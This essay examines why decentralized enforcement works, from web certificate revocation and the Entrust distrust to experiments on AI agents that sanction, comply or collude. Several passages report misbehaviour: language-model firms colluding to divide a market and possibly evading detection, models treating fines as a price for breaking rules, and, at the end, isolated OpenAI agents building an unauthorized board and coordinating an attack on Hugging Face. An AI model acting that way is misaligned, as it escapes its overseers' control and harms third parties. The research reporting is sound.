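When someone opens her bank's website, her browser checks whether the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. The site sends a certificate, a file that links the bank's domain name to a public key. The site also proves that it holds the matching private key, which only the bank should have.

A company or nonprofit called a certificate authority, or issuer, signs the certificate. It first checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by having the applicant post specific data there. Each browser relies on a list of trusted issuers. Any issuer can sign a certificate for any domain, so one careless issuer can put every website at risk (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015, *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*).

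A thief who copies the bank's private key can impersonate the bank until its certificate expires. The bank can ask the issuer to revoke the certificate by publishing a signed statement that nobody should accept it any more. The issuer is a classification institution, like the dyer in the yarn town. It can declare the certificate bad, but only browsers can refuse connections that use it.

### Lists and live queries

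The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), in which an issuer publishes the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked. The browser downloads the list and looks for the serial number of the certificate it is checking. Liu and colleagues found that the median certificate's list was 51 KB, but the largest was 76 MB, and nearly all lists expired within a day. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) cites a finding that only 86.1 percent of the locations where issuers published these lists were available over a three-month period.

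The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the download with a query about a single certificate. The issuer's server replies "good," "revoked" or "unknown." In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, wrote that the median query took about 300 milliseconds and the mean was nearly a second. The page was delayed during that time. Each query also revealed to the issuer which site a person was visiting.

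Stapling avoids most of this. The website periodically fetches a signed statement of whether its certificate has been revoked and sends it to visitors along with the certificate. But website administrators had to switch stapling on, and in March 2015 only about 3 percent of certificates were used on sites where every server supported it.

### When no answer arrives

A query can fail for innocent reasons, such as the issuer's server being down or a hotel's Wi-Fi blocking everything except its own login page. Browser makers must decide whether the browser then rejects the certificate (a hard-fail) or accepts it (a soft-fail).

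In *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011), Langley tested several browsers by making every revocation check fail. Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari still opened the page, with little or no sign of a problem. Chrome showed a small warning on some systems, which he expected most people to ignore.

Soft-failing makes the check nearly useless against someone who has stolen a site's key. To use the key, the thief has to intercept traffic between the user and the site. If he does this by running a fake Wi-Fi network, he can also block the browser's revocation query, and the browser will accept the revoked certificate. Langley compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash." If the thief has instead taken control of the site, the query may get through, but he can get a new certificate from another issuer.

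Hard-failing stops the thief but also blocks many honest visits. Suppose one visit in 1,000 fails because the issuer doesn't respond, and one in a million meets a thief with a revoked certificate. A strict browser would then block 1,000 honest visits for every attack it prevented. The user could load the same page in another browser and conclude that the strict one was faulty. The strict browser's maker would lose users because the issuers' servers didn't respond.

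If every browser had hard-failed, users would have gained nothing by switching, and issuers would have had to keep their servers running. Liu and colleagues favored hard-failing partly because it might push issuers to do so. Langley argued in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that hard-failing would be dangerous even if every browser did it, because attackers could take down many websites by overloading one issuer's server. Liu and colleagues answered that issuers could spread copies of their signed statements across many servers.

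CASC (2014), a group of issuers, preferred marking certificates so that browsers would reject them unless the website supplied a stapled answer. But *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites research that found issuers' servers too unreliable for this. So it is not obvious that browser makers would have served their users better by refusing together, at least until the servers improved.

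In Hadfield and Weingast's proof, everyone can get a definite ruling before deciding what to do. A revocation was a single ruling that nobody could forge, but a browser could not count on receiving it before having to open the page.

### Heartbleed

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL that could let attackers steal a server's private key. The owner of a vulnerable site had to fix the software, obtain a new certificate with a new key, and have the old certificate revoked.

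After Heartbleed, owners were slow to replace and revoke their certificates. Netcraft's *Revoke the time is nigh* counted more than 80,000 revocations in the first eight days, when over 500,000 certificates were at risk. Dumitraș (2014) reports that after three weeks, owners had failed to revoke over 87 percent of the vulnerable certificates and to replace over 73 percent. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, reports that 60 percent of owners who got a new certificate left the old one unrevoked, so a thief with the old key could keep using it.

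Even so, Heartbleed greatly increased the number of revocations. Liu and colleagues found that issuers had revoked over 8 percent of unexpired certificates by March 2015, compared with a little over 1 percent before the flaw became public.

Liu and colleagues then tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. With default settings, none both checked every certificate and refused to connect whenever it couldn't find out if one had been revoked. No mobile browser checked for revocation at all. Chrome mostly checked only "extended validation" certificates, for which issuers verify the owner's identity more carefully. Internet Explorer 11 came closest, since it rejected a site's own certificate if it couldn't learn whether that certificate had been revoked. One browser could therefore refuse such connections even when others allowed them, though the researchers did not measure whether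 Microsoft lost users as a result.

Liu and colleagues also describe a vicious circle. Administrators argued that revoking certificates was pointless because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers argued that checking was pointless because administrators rarely revoked. Neither group could gain much by changing alone.

### A list inside the browser

Starting in 2012, Google took a different approach. It planned to drop most live queries and instead send Chrome users a list of revoked certificates through the browser's update system. The list is then already on the user's computer when she opens a site, so a thief would have to block her updates from the moment of the revocation, which is much harder than blocking one query.

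But Google limited the list to 250 KB, and Liu and colleagues found that it included only 0.35 percent of about 11.5 million revocations. Google wanted to include serious revocations and leave out administrative ones, such as when a company replaces a certificate early. Langley acknowledged in 2014, however, that issuers mostly hadn't sorted their revocations this way, and about half still come without a stated reason.

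Firefox's system, CRLite, also includes the administrative revocations. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, uses public logs of the certificates that issuers have signed and collects the revocations for those certificates. It encodes the revocations in a filter, a compact data structure that recognizes every revoked certificate but also flags some valid ones by mistake. Because the logs also list the valid certificates, Mozilla can find these mistakes in advance and build a second filter to correct them. Mozilla's *CRLite* gives the following figures for 2025.

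| Source of revocations | Approximate daily download | Share of revocations included |
|---|---|---|
| All issuers' published lists | 300 MB | All |
| Chrome's list | 600 kB | 1% |
| CRLite | 300 kB | All |

Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and announced that Firefox 142 would stop making OCSP queries for ordinary certificates. As CRLite took over 80 percent of revocation checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. By late 2025 Mozilla was extending CRLite to Firefox for Android and claimed that no other browser offered similar protection.

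Mozilla did not need other browser makers to join it in enforcing revocations. Firefox no longer has to choose between ignoring an unanswered revocation check and blocking an honest site, which removes most of the disadvantage of enforcing alone. Its position is now more like that of a mail server with a spam blocklist. The remaining disadvantage is that a site that carelessly keeps using a revoked certificate may work in Chrome but fail in Firefox. Such sites were uncommon in 2015, when fewer than 1 percent of the certificates in use had been revoked.

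### Certificates that expire sooner

Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, shut down its OCSP service on August 6, 2025, and now publishes revocations only as lists. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, since a court or government could compel an issuer to record who visits which site. The service had also become a burden to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. Ristić, in *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking*, suggests that the approaching shutdown may have pushed Mozilla to finish CRLite.

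Issuers are also shortening certificate lifetimes. Langley recommended this in 2011, arguing that if certificates were valid for only a few days, an owner could in effect revoke one by not renewing it. Browsers already reject expired certificates and need only a clock to do so, so hardly anyone would notice if an issuer's server went down for six hours.

In 2025 a certificate could last up to 398 days. A contributor to the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP* notes that the industry limit will fall to 47 days by 2029, and that certificates lasting about six days will be an option. De Wet writes in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* that the change to 45-day certificates affects 700 million websites. If a thief steals a key at a random moment and nobody notices, he can use it for 199 days on average with a 398-day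 certificate, about 24 days with a 47-day one, and three days with a six-day one.

Shorter lifetimes also limit how long a browser can keep accepting a certificate without hearing from its issuer. A soft-failing browser accepts a certificate if it gets no response about whether it has been revoked, and it can keep doing so until the certificate expires. If certificates last only a few days, the browser will soon reject one that the issuer doesn't renew.

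### How browser makers dropped Entrust

Browser makers have been much more effective at punishing issuers. Google, Mozilla and Apple each decide which issuers their software trusts, and an issuer that loses this trust can no longer sell certificates that work on ordinary websites.

Issuers must follow the standards of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body, and each browser maker's own policy. Google's policy requires an issuer to provide Chrome users with value that exceeds the risk of trusting it. An issuer that makes a mistake must report it publicly and revoke the faulty certificates within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault.

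Entrust, an established American issuer, repeatedly missed these deadlines. Many of its mistakes were minor. In one case it issued 322 certificates that misstated the owner's jurisdiction. It delayed revoking them after eight customers objected, some because they had frozen changes to their systems for the end of the year. Hadfield and Weingast recommend a neutral judge, but an issuer has to rule against its own paying customers. In 2024 Entrust misread another rule and, according to Mozilla, deliberately went on issuing faulty certificates after discovering the problem.

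Mozilla published a list of the incidents and asked Entrust for a full report by June 7, 2024. Members of a public mailing list compared the report with seven promises Entrust had made in 2020 and found that it repeated some of them almost unchanged. They also criticized Entrust for charging customers extra for automated renewal, which makes it easier to replace certificates quickly. One member objected that customers, not Mozilla, should punish Entrust for its prices.

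Google acted first, announcing on June 27 in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates. It cited six years of compliance failures and eventually set the cutoff at November 11. On July 31, Wilson (2024) announced in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Mozilla would do the same for certificates issued after November 30, because Entrust's new promises were not meaningfully different from those it had broken. Apple chose November 15, according to DigiCert, a rival issuer. A member of the mailing list asked why Mozilla had not used Google's date, since a site owner who tested a certificate in only one browser might wrongly conclude that it worked everywhere.

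In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blamed a misinterpretation of the rules and expressed disappointment. Entrust lost its power to issue trusted certificates, but it could keep serving its customers because it arranged for another issuer, SSL.com, to sign their certificates while Entrust continued to vet the applicants.

Browser makers lost little by refusing Entrust's new certificates. Existing certificates kept working, so users had no reason to switch browsers, and website owners had months to find another issuer. One large browser could probably have enforced the decision alone, because few public websites could get by with a certificate that Chrome rejected. The browser makers decided separately, but there were only a few of them, and each enforced its own judgment of Entrust. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether many independent actors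 will enforce the rulings of a body that cannot punish.

Many other programs use copies of Mozilla's list of trusted issuers, and they were likely to misapply its decision because the copies are usually in a format that cannot record a cutoff date. Before the cutoff, Ayer found in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that most of these programs would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject even the old ones that Mozilla meant to keep valid.

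## Do artificial agents learn to sanction what a public classifier forbids?

Artificial agents can learn to sanction what a public classifier forbids, at least when the experimenter rewards them for correct sanctions. The weavers in the yarn town give up something of their own to enforce a public ruling, and even the experiments closest to that case do not show agents doing the same.

The agents in most of these experiments have more choice than a mail server, which enforces a blocklist because an engineer sets it to. Some learn by reinforcement, trying different actions and gradually repeating those that earn the most reward. Others use a language model to choose each action.

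### What harmless rules reveal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. The Awá rule about dark feathers is silly in this sense, however much the Awá care about it. A speed limit is "important" because other people are safer when drivers obey it. The researchers built a simulation based on Hadfield and Weingast's model to find out why groups might enforce silly rules.

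Each simulated group starts with 100 agents. In every interaction, two of them, a possible victim and a bystander, meet an outsider who may break a rule. Some agents are punishers, who always punish violations and signal this in advance, which slightly lowers their payoff. The rest never punish as bystanders. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if he doesn't. When the rule is silly, the victim gains or loses nothing either way.

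Belonging to a group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. The agents don't know the true share, but they revise their estimates after each interaction, and any agent can leave permanently. Silly rules let them learn about bystanders when nothing is at stake. If nine interactions in ten involve a silly rule, an agent can observe ten bystanders for each interaction that might hurt it.

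Whether this helped depended on what the agents already knew. When 60 percent were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of it, silly rules only lowered payoffs. Groups with many silly rules soon collapsed if each signal took 0.02 from a punisher's payoff. At that rate, signaling in ten interactions took 0.2, which canceled the average gain of 0.2 that an important rule gave a possible victim.

When the agents were unsure and signals lowered their rewards only slightly, silly rules helped groups survive. When nine-tenths of interactions involved silly rules, about 75 percent of groups still existed after 250 time steps, with around 50 members on average. Some groups with fewer silly rules also survived, but only after losing most of their members. When only 40 percent of agents were punishers, so that members did better by leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

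In the yarn town, the dyer could similarly make rulings about how to tie a bundle. A brief, easy protest over a wrongly tied bundle would show each weaver whether the other still followed the dyer. But this would work only if weavers who join easy protests also join boycotts that require more sacrifice. In the simulation they always do, because punishers punish every violation. Its agents also never decide whether to become punishers, so the simulation doesn't explain how they might learn to enforce rules, only how they might learn about enforcement.

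### Agents that learn to punish

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) studied how agents learn to enforce rules, using multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn in a shared environment. In *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior*, Köster and colleagues (2022) had agents forage for berries, one kind of which was poisonous, but only after a delay. The environment rewarded agents for punishing those that broke a rule. Agents avoided the poisonous berry better when others punished those that ate it. Adding a rule against a harmless berry improved their results further, because it gave them more practice at punishing.

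In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents learn for themselves what to punish. Every agent could see every sanction and used this information to train its own classifier of approved and disapproved conduct. The researchers also gave each agent a motive to punish in line with the group.

Social norms did emerge, but they were customs like those of the Awá, and no agent could change them with an announcement.

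### A rule displayed on an altar

*Altared Environments* (2024) adds a classification institution that agents can see. Sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colors. Eating a berry earns an agent a reward of 1, or 2 if the berry is its favorite color, which is red for half of the agents and green for the other half. Planting earns nothing, so each agent would rather leave it to the others. Berries ripen faster when more of them are the same color, so the group does best if everyone plants one color, even though half of the agents may prefer another.

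An agent can "zap" another, which lowers the target's reward by 10. Agents take on the color of the berry they last planted, and after eating they may turn gray until they plant again. This lets the others recognize an agent that has planted the wrong color or stopped planting. The experiment compares three conditions.

| Condition | Where agents can find the rule | Zapping a violator earns | Zapping a red agent earns |
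|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | There is no rule | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden rule | Only in the rewards for zapping | 10 | −10 |
| Altar | In the rewards and on the altar | 10 | −10 |

The net reward of 10 is a reward of 20 minus a penalty of 10. The altar is a patch in the center of the map that shows red berries, and an agent that steps on it remembers what it saw. At first, the agents do not know that the display is related to the rewards for zapping.

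Without a rule, the agents failed to settle on one color. Under both the hidden rule and the altar, more than 95 percent of the berries ended up the same color. The altar group earned the most, even without counting the payoffs for zapping others.

The two groups with a rule differed more in how they maintained it. Once nearly all the berries were red, agents were tempted to eat without planting. In the hidden-rule group, agents mostly stopped zapping, and several stopped planting or planted other colors. In the altar group, correct zaps increased throughout training. Incorrect zaps declined in both groups.

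The experiment's main limit is that the environment rewards agents for punishing correctly. An agent gets as much reward for one correct zap as for five of its favorite berries, whereas a weaver gives up 20 to join a boycott. The weavers would be in the agents' position if a town official paid them for every boycott that matched the dyer's rulings. The experiment therefore assumes the incentive to punish that Hadfield and Weingast set out to explain.

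The altar always showed red, so an agent could learn to zap everyone who wasn't red without looking at the altar. The altar group's better results suggest that the display helped, but researchers would have to change its color to find out whether the agents were following it or repeating a habit. *Altared Environments* leaves changing rules and competing altars to future research. The free-sanctioning group had neither a rule nor a reward for punishing, so its failure does not show which absence mattered.

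### Which chieftain has authority?

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) ask whether a newcomer can tell which of several institutions a community follows. Many patterns of punishment could support cooperation, so the agents in their model have to settle on one. Each agent chooses a way of classifying conduct and sanctions the others accordingly. A classification institution solves the problem if it implements a correlated equilibrium, like the coin toss between the two neighbors, so that no agent gains by being the only one to depart from its classifications.

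A chieftain whom everyone ignores fails this test, even if his orders are clear. The test also depends on what agents gain and lose by sanctioning, but the experiments do not measure these payoffs.

The experiments take place in an imaginary village where agents harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. One or more chieftains announce in each round which fruit to pick. The established villagers follow programmed behavior and sanction others by criticizing them. The newcomer is a language-model agent instructed to "be a good citizen."

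Some newcomers have a "normative module," an extra part that predicts, before the agent acts, whether the community would criticize the action and whether each chieftain would. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose views match the community's. If each mismatch halved a chieftain's weight, for instance, four mismatches would reduce it to one-sixteenth.

In the first experiment, the only chieftain recommended apples, but the villagers picked another fruit and criticized anyone who obeyed him. A newcomer with the module still picked apples when there was only one villager, but almost never when there were five. A newcomer without the module kept picking many apples despite the criticism.

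In the second experiment, several chieftains gave orders and the villagers followed one of them. The newcomer with the module picked the right fruit at least 90 percent of the time in every setup. Without the module it often failed, especially when there were few villagers to criticize it. The researchers ran each setup only three times.

The newcomer therefore worked out whom the others consulted, a problem that Hadfield and Weingast's model leaves out because everyone in its yarn town already knows. But the villagers were programmed to criticize and lost nothing by doing so. The researchers told the agents that the village did better with a single crop but gave them no actual payoff from it. The results provide little evidence on whether agents would establish a chieftain's authority in the first place or give something up to maintain it.

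### Learning an unwritten rule

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, removed the chieftains. Two established agents discuss difficult exam questions and share their reasoning only with agents that follow their rule. The study uses 48 arbitrary rules, such as replacing the word "because" with the made-up word "brimble." A newcomer that breaks the rule receives only the words "No response." It has good reason to learn the rule, because seeing the others' reasoning improves its answers.

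A newcomer that could only look back over its last ten debates rarely worked out the rule, even with help from a leading language model. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 percent. Adding any of several modules for inferring the rule helped considerably, but success varied with the type of rule and the model behind the module.

The researchers also gave the established agents habits unrelated to the rule, and the newcomer copied these too. In one case the rule required only a certain symbol, but the newcomer concluded that it also had to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish." The copying continued even when the researchers penalized it.

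A public ruling would probably have prevented the mistake, because it separates what a group punishes from what its members happen to do. Wynn and colleagues deliberately left the rule unpublished, since stating it would have made the experiment a test of following instructions. The established agents also followed a fixed procedure for refusals, so they did not have to decide whether enforcing the rule was worth the trouble.

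### Will language models pay to punish?

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tests language models in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. In one version, players can then pay to punish one another. This option raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens among human players, but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among language-model agents, depending on the size of the model.

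The agents often punished the wrong players. Players who contributed more received more punishment, and some agents targeted the most generous player from the start. The agents did not seem to be retaliating, since receiving punishment in one round had almost no connection with punishing others in the next.

Nobody in this game announced which contributions were too low. Hadfield and Weingast would expect punishment to be less effective without a shared classification, but the human players cooperated more than the agents did under the same conditions, so the missing classifier is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The human players may have brought a shared idea of fairness that the agents lacked or didn't use.

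*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose in each round between a group whose members could pay to sanction one another and a group without sanctions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, became free riders, perhaps because reasoning makes it easier to see the advantage of letting others pay for enforcement.

A language model may behave differently when it is the only possible punisher. In *Outraged AI* (2025), humans and language models played 60 rounds as an observer who could punish unfairness between two other players. The paper concludes that the models prioritized emotion over cost. In one example from *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), DeepSeek-v3 paid $5 to punish a player who had kept $18 of $30. The model was playing a particular individual and cited that person's "high moral identity"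 to explain its decision.

The agents in *Outraged AI* showed something like the taste for justice that Hadfield and Weingast leave out of their theory. Such a taste could make third-party punishment easier to get from language models than from self-interested weavers. But an agent that punishes whatever seems unfair to it is using idiosyncratic logic and might ignore a ruling it disagreed with. The other two players in the experiment were simulated, so it did not test whether punishment deterred them.

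### Published rules and fines

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how language models respond to a public rule when someone else enforces it. Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to save money. For purchases over $1,000, a state regulation favored suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

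When the researchers stated the regulation as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4, while five other models stayed at 100. Even if the fine had been certain, it would only have canceled the saving from choosing an uncertified supplier, so some models seem to have treated it as a price for breaking the rule. Gemini returned to 100 percent when the fine was large and an audit was likely.

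Across all the wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for one model to 89.5 percent for another. The researchers ran each combination only 25 times per model, so any single percentage could easily be off by ten points.

Some models complied far more often when they were told that someone else had been punished. Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time when the researchers told it only that the regulation existed and that the fine was small, and 92 percent when they added that another company had been fined. Gemini's compliance rose from 12 to 80 percent. A boycott of one yarn seller might similarly affect other sellers who hear about it. But under the same wording and fine, every model's compliance fell to 9 percent or less when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline.

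Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found that a rule without sanctions had little effect. Two firms run by language models repeatedly decided how much of each of two products to make. They could raise their profits by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product. The researchers ran this market 90 times under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
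|---|---|
| No rule | 50% |
| A written ban in the firms' instructions | 44.4% |
| Published rules with automatic sanctions | 5.6% |

Under the third condition, one program looked for signs of collusion and another imposed penalties. The penalties started with a warning, rose to fines of 35 to 100 percent of a firm's profit for the round, and ended with temporary removal from the market. Each firm received a notice of its status every round. In a companion paper, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain the theory behind this design, which is meant to make compliance the agent's best choice instead of relying on its values.

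A written ban did little here, although most of the purchasing assistants obeyed a bare requirement. This could be partly because the purchasing rule was clearer. A supplier either has a certificate or doesn't, whereas a firm might make mostly the product it can produce cheaply without regarding this as collusion. The firms also had many rounds to discover what was profitable.

The sanctions worked, but they did not make punishment rare. The program took action against a firm in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in total. In Hadfield and Weingast's equilibrium, by contrast, boycotts are rare.

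The program also looked for collusion partly by measuring how far the firms had divided the market, and the researchers used the same measure to score the results. The firms might have colluded in ways that neither the program nor the score would detect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to get around fixed thresholds.

### Warnings on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers can look for enforcement outside an experiment. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analyzed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They classified 18.4 percent of the posts as "action-inducing" because those posts contained words such as "run," "use" or "should." They counted a comment as norm enforcement if it included a warning such as "unsafe" or "don't do this."

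Action-inducing posts received a larger share of these warnings than other posts. Most comments on both kinds of post were neutral, and agreement was more common overall than warnings. Manik and Wang interpret the pattern as an early form of social regulation among agents.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Readers have more reason to mention safety when a post is about running a program, whether or not they want to enforce a norm, and a post is not risky just because it contains the word "use." At least 85 percent of the posts had no comments. Manik and Wang had no data on whether any agent followed the advice in a post or changed its behavior after a warning. An agent gives up very little by writing a warning, so a warning would not show that the agent was willing to make a sacrifice.

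### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

A test of Hadfield and Weingast's theory would need a public ruling, agents who choose to enforce it even when doing so leaves them worse off, and potential wrongdoers who respond to the threat of enforcement. Each study includes some of these elements.

| Study | Public ruling | Who sanctions, and at what cost | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Altared Environments* | Yes | Other agents, who earn a profit | Nearly all berries the same color |
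| Sarkar and colleagues | Yes | Programmed villagers, at no cost | Newcomer adapts if it has the module |
| Wynn and colleagues | No | Programmed agents, at no cost | Newcomer adapts in some cases |
| *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* | No | Other agents, at their own expense | No increase in cooperation |
| Okamoto and colleagues | Yes | The state, in a hypothetical case | Varies widely between models |
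| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Yes | A central program | Much less collusion |
| Manik and Wang | No | Other agents, at almost no cost | Unknown |

None of these studies tests whether a public classifier's rulings lead agents to punish voluntarily what it forbids. The public goods game comes closest on voluntary punishment, and a researcher could add a classifier that announces the minimum contribution. If the theory applies to these agents, they should stop punishing generous players and start punishing those who contribute less than the minimum. Changing the minimum halfway through would show whether the agents were following the announcements.

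A further test could examine why artificial agents punish. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) compares language-model agents who know that a future partner will hear about their decision to punish with agents whose decision stays private. The weavers boycott so that others will keep expecting them to boycott. Agents with the same motive should enforce a public ruling more often when others can see them, while agents who punish because they value justice should enforce it about as often in private as in public.

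## What would a population of AI agents need to enforce shared rulings?

To enforce shared rulings, AI agents would need a stake in future dealings, records of conduct that others can check, identities that offenders cannot discard, and a way to refuse to deal without losing much. The weavers in the yarn town have most of these because they live near one another for years. Engineers would have to build them for agents, and so far they have built only parts of what is needed.

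### Agents that last, or owners who do

A weaver joins a boycott because she expects to keep buying yarn for years, but many AI agents do one task and stop. An agent that cares only about its current purchase has a discount factor of zero, so no ruling could make a boycott worthwhile for it.

The stake can belong to the agent's owner rather than the agent. A company that starts a new purchasing agent every morning still suffers next month if its suppliers cheat. But the agent has to act on the company's interest, and an owner who tells it only to find the lowest price has in effect told it to ignore boycotts.

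An agent could also outlast its owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner dies.

Faster trading makes punishment easier to justify but hardly makes the seller easier to deter. Suppose the weavers traded a thousand times a week and a boycott lasted for one trade. If they were as patient from week to week as before, the discount factor between trades would be about 0.9999, and r would have to be only about 0.0001 instead of 0.11. Two boycotters could deter the seller only if cheating saved him less than 40, compared with about 38.6 before.

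### Seeing what happened, and who did it

In the model, both weavers see every delivery. When two programs make a deal, outsiders learn about it only if somebody keeps a record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results so that investigators can reconstruct a failure, and reports that the AIUC-1 standard already requires this. But a company's private log does not help another company's agent decide whom to avoid unless that agent, or a classifier it relies on, has access to the log. That access could expose the business of everyone in it.

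The log must also show which agent acted, which is hard when many agents are identical copies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes an identifier for each instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, memory and tools. The identifier could carry certificates, which are checkable claims about the agent, for example about how it handles private data. Whoever issued a certificate could revoke it.

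Chan and colleagues would also let people link an agent to a person or company, as a license plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only to someone with a good reason to ask, such as a lawsuit.

### The price of a new name

In the yarn town, a joint boycott costs the seller 45 in present value, more than the 35 he saves by cheating. If he could instead return the following week under a new name, and the weavers traded with him as usual, he would cheat whenever the new name cost him less than about 39.

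The town could charge every newcomer 39. An honest seller who stays would earn that back within a week, but an agent with one small job to do would never pay it. Linking agents to their owners avoids this problem, because a new name still leads back to the same owner.

A penalty's effect depends on whom it targets. If other agents refuse only the instance that cheated, its owner can start another copy. If they refuse every agent that runs on the same model, they punish many people who did nothing wrong, as Spamhaus does when it lists a whole block of addresses. Refusing all of the owner's agents is usually best, though an owner with several shell companies may still evade the penalty.

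False identities can mislead the punishers too. Chan and colleagues warn of Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many identities to undermine a network. A weaver who posed as twenty weavers might make a dyer's support look much wider than it was.

Thieves can also take over a genuine identity. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, reports that a breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access tokens belonging to agents. Someone has to revoke a stolen credential quickly, and other agents have to learn of the revocation before they rely on the credential. For years, web certificate revocation failed at that second step.

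### Making refusal cheap

A boycott costs each weaver 20 because the town has only one yarn seller. If a second seller offered her a deal worth 18, she would give up only 2, and r would have to be only about 0.01. An agent that can compare hundreds of suppliers in a second will often find a good alternative like this. When it can't, its owner pays for the boycott and may tell it to stop.

Certificates could give agents a more direct reason to refuse. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn agents away from others that lack certain safeguards, as browsers warn about websites without encryption. An agent that heeds the warning protects itself whatever other agents do, so it is closer to a mail server blocking spam than to a weaver. If enough agents heeded the warnings, developers would want to earn the certificates.

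That works only if the certificates are reliable. TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often failed to check them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from being certified.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues doubt that AI agents have reliable equivalents of conscience or concern for reputation, so they leave enforcement to a central system instead of volunteers. This system, the governance graph, was used in the experiment with colluding firms. One program, the oracle, looks for violations of a public rulebook, and another, the controller, penalizes them. The rulebook states who must or must not do what, under which conditions, and what happens if they disobey. Each penalty lowers an agent's standing, for instance to "suspended," and the standing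 determines what the agent may still do. An agent can regain full standing through good behavior.

An agent does best to comply if the penalty exceeds the most it could gain by breaking a rule. This assumes that the oracle catches every violation. If it caught only half, deterring a seller who saved 35 by cheating would require a penalty of more than 70.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also argue that their approach suits large populations. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs that might collude, while the graph needs checking only once, however many agents it governs. This seems optimistic, because somebody still has to make sure the oracle detects new kinds of collusion, and larger populations can probably find more of them.

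This isn't decentralized enforcement, because the controller does the punishing. It could become decentralized if the oracle took on the dyer's role and other agents looked up an agent's standing and refused to deal with it while it was suspended.

### When the punishers are copies

Many agents run on the same few models, which may help them predict one another. Suppose two weavers each misread one ruling in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they both read a ruling correctly 81 percent of the time and disagree 18 percent of the time. If they are perfect copies with the same information, they are both right 90 percent of the time and never disagree. Hadfield and Weingast's theory suggests that fewer disagreements would make enforcement more stable, because a weaver who misses a boycott casts doubt on her future support.

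An innocent seller might prefer the independent weavers, because they would both misread his case and boycott him together one time in a hundred, while copies would do so one time in ten. If the seller ran on the same model as the copies, he could perhaps foresee the mistake and avoid the conduct, but a seller on a different model would have no warning. A trick that made one copy excuse a real offense would probably also work on the rest.

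Real copies have different instructions and histories, so their mistakes would overlap only partly. The amount of overlap would have to be measured in each population.

### Whose word did the agents take?

Agents also have to agree on whose rulings count. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they gave and took orders.

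The agent that started the board passed its work to a second agent, which became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. The investigators picked 30 agents at random, and nine of them had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents also announced holds and vetoes to tell others to leave something alone, and the others often complied. One agent noticed that many of its peers were ignoring a hold but decided to keep respecting it.

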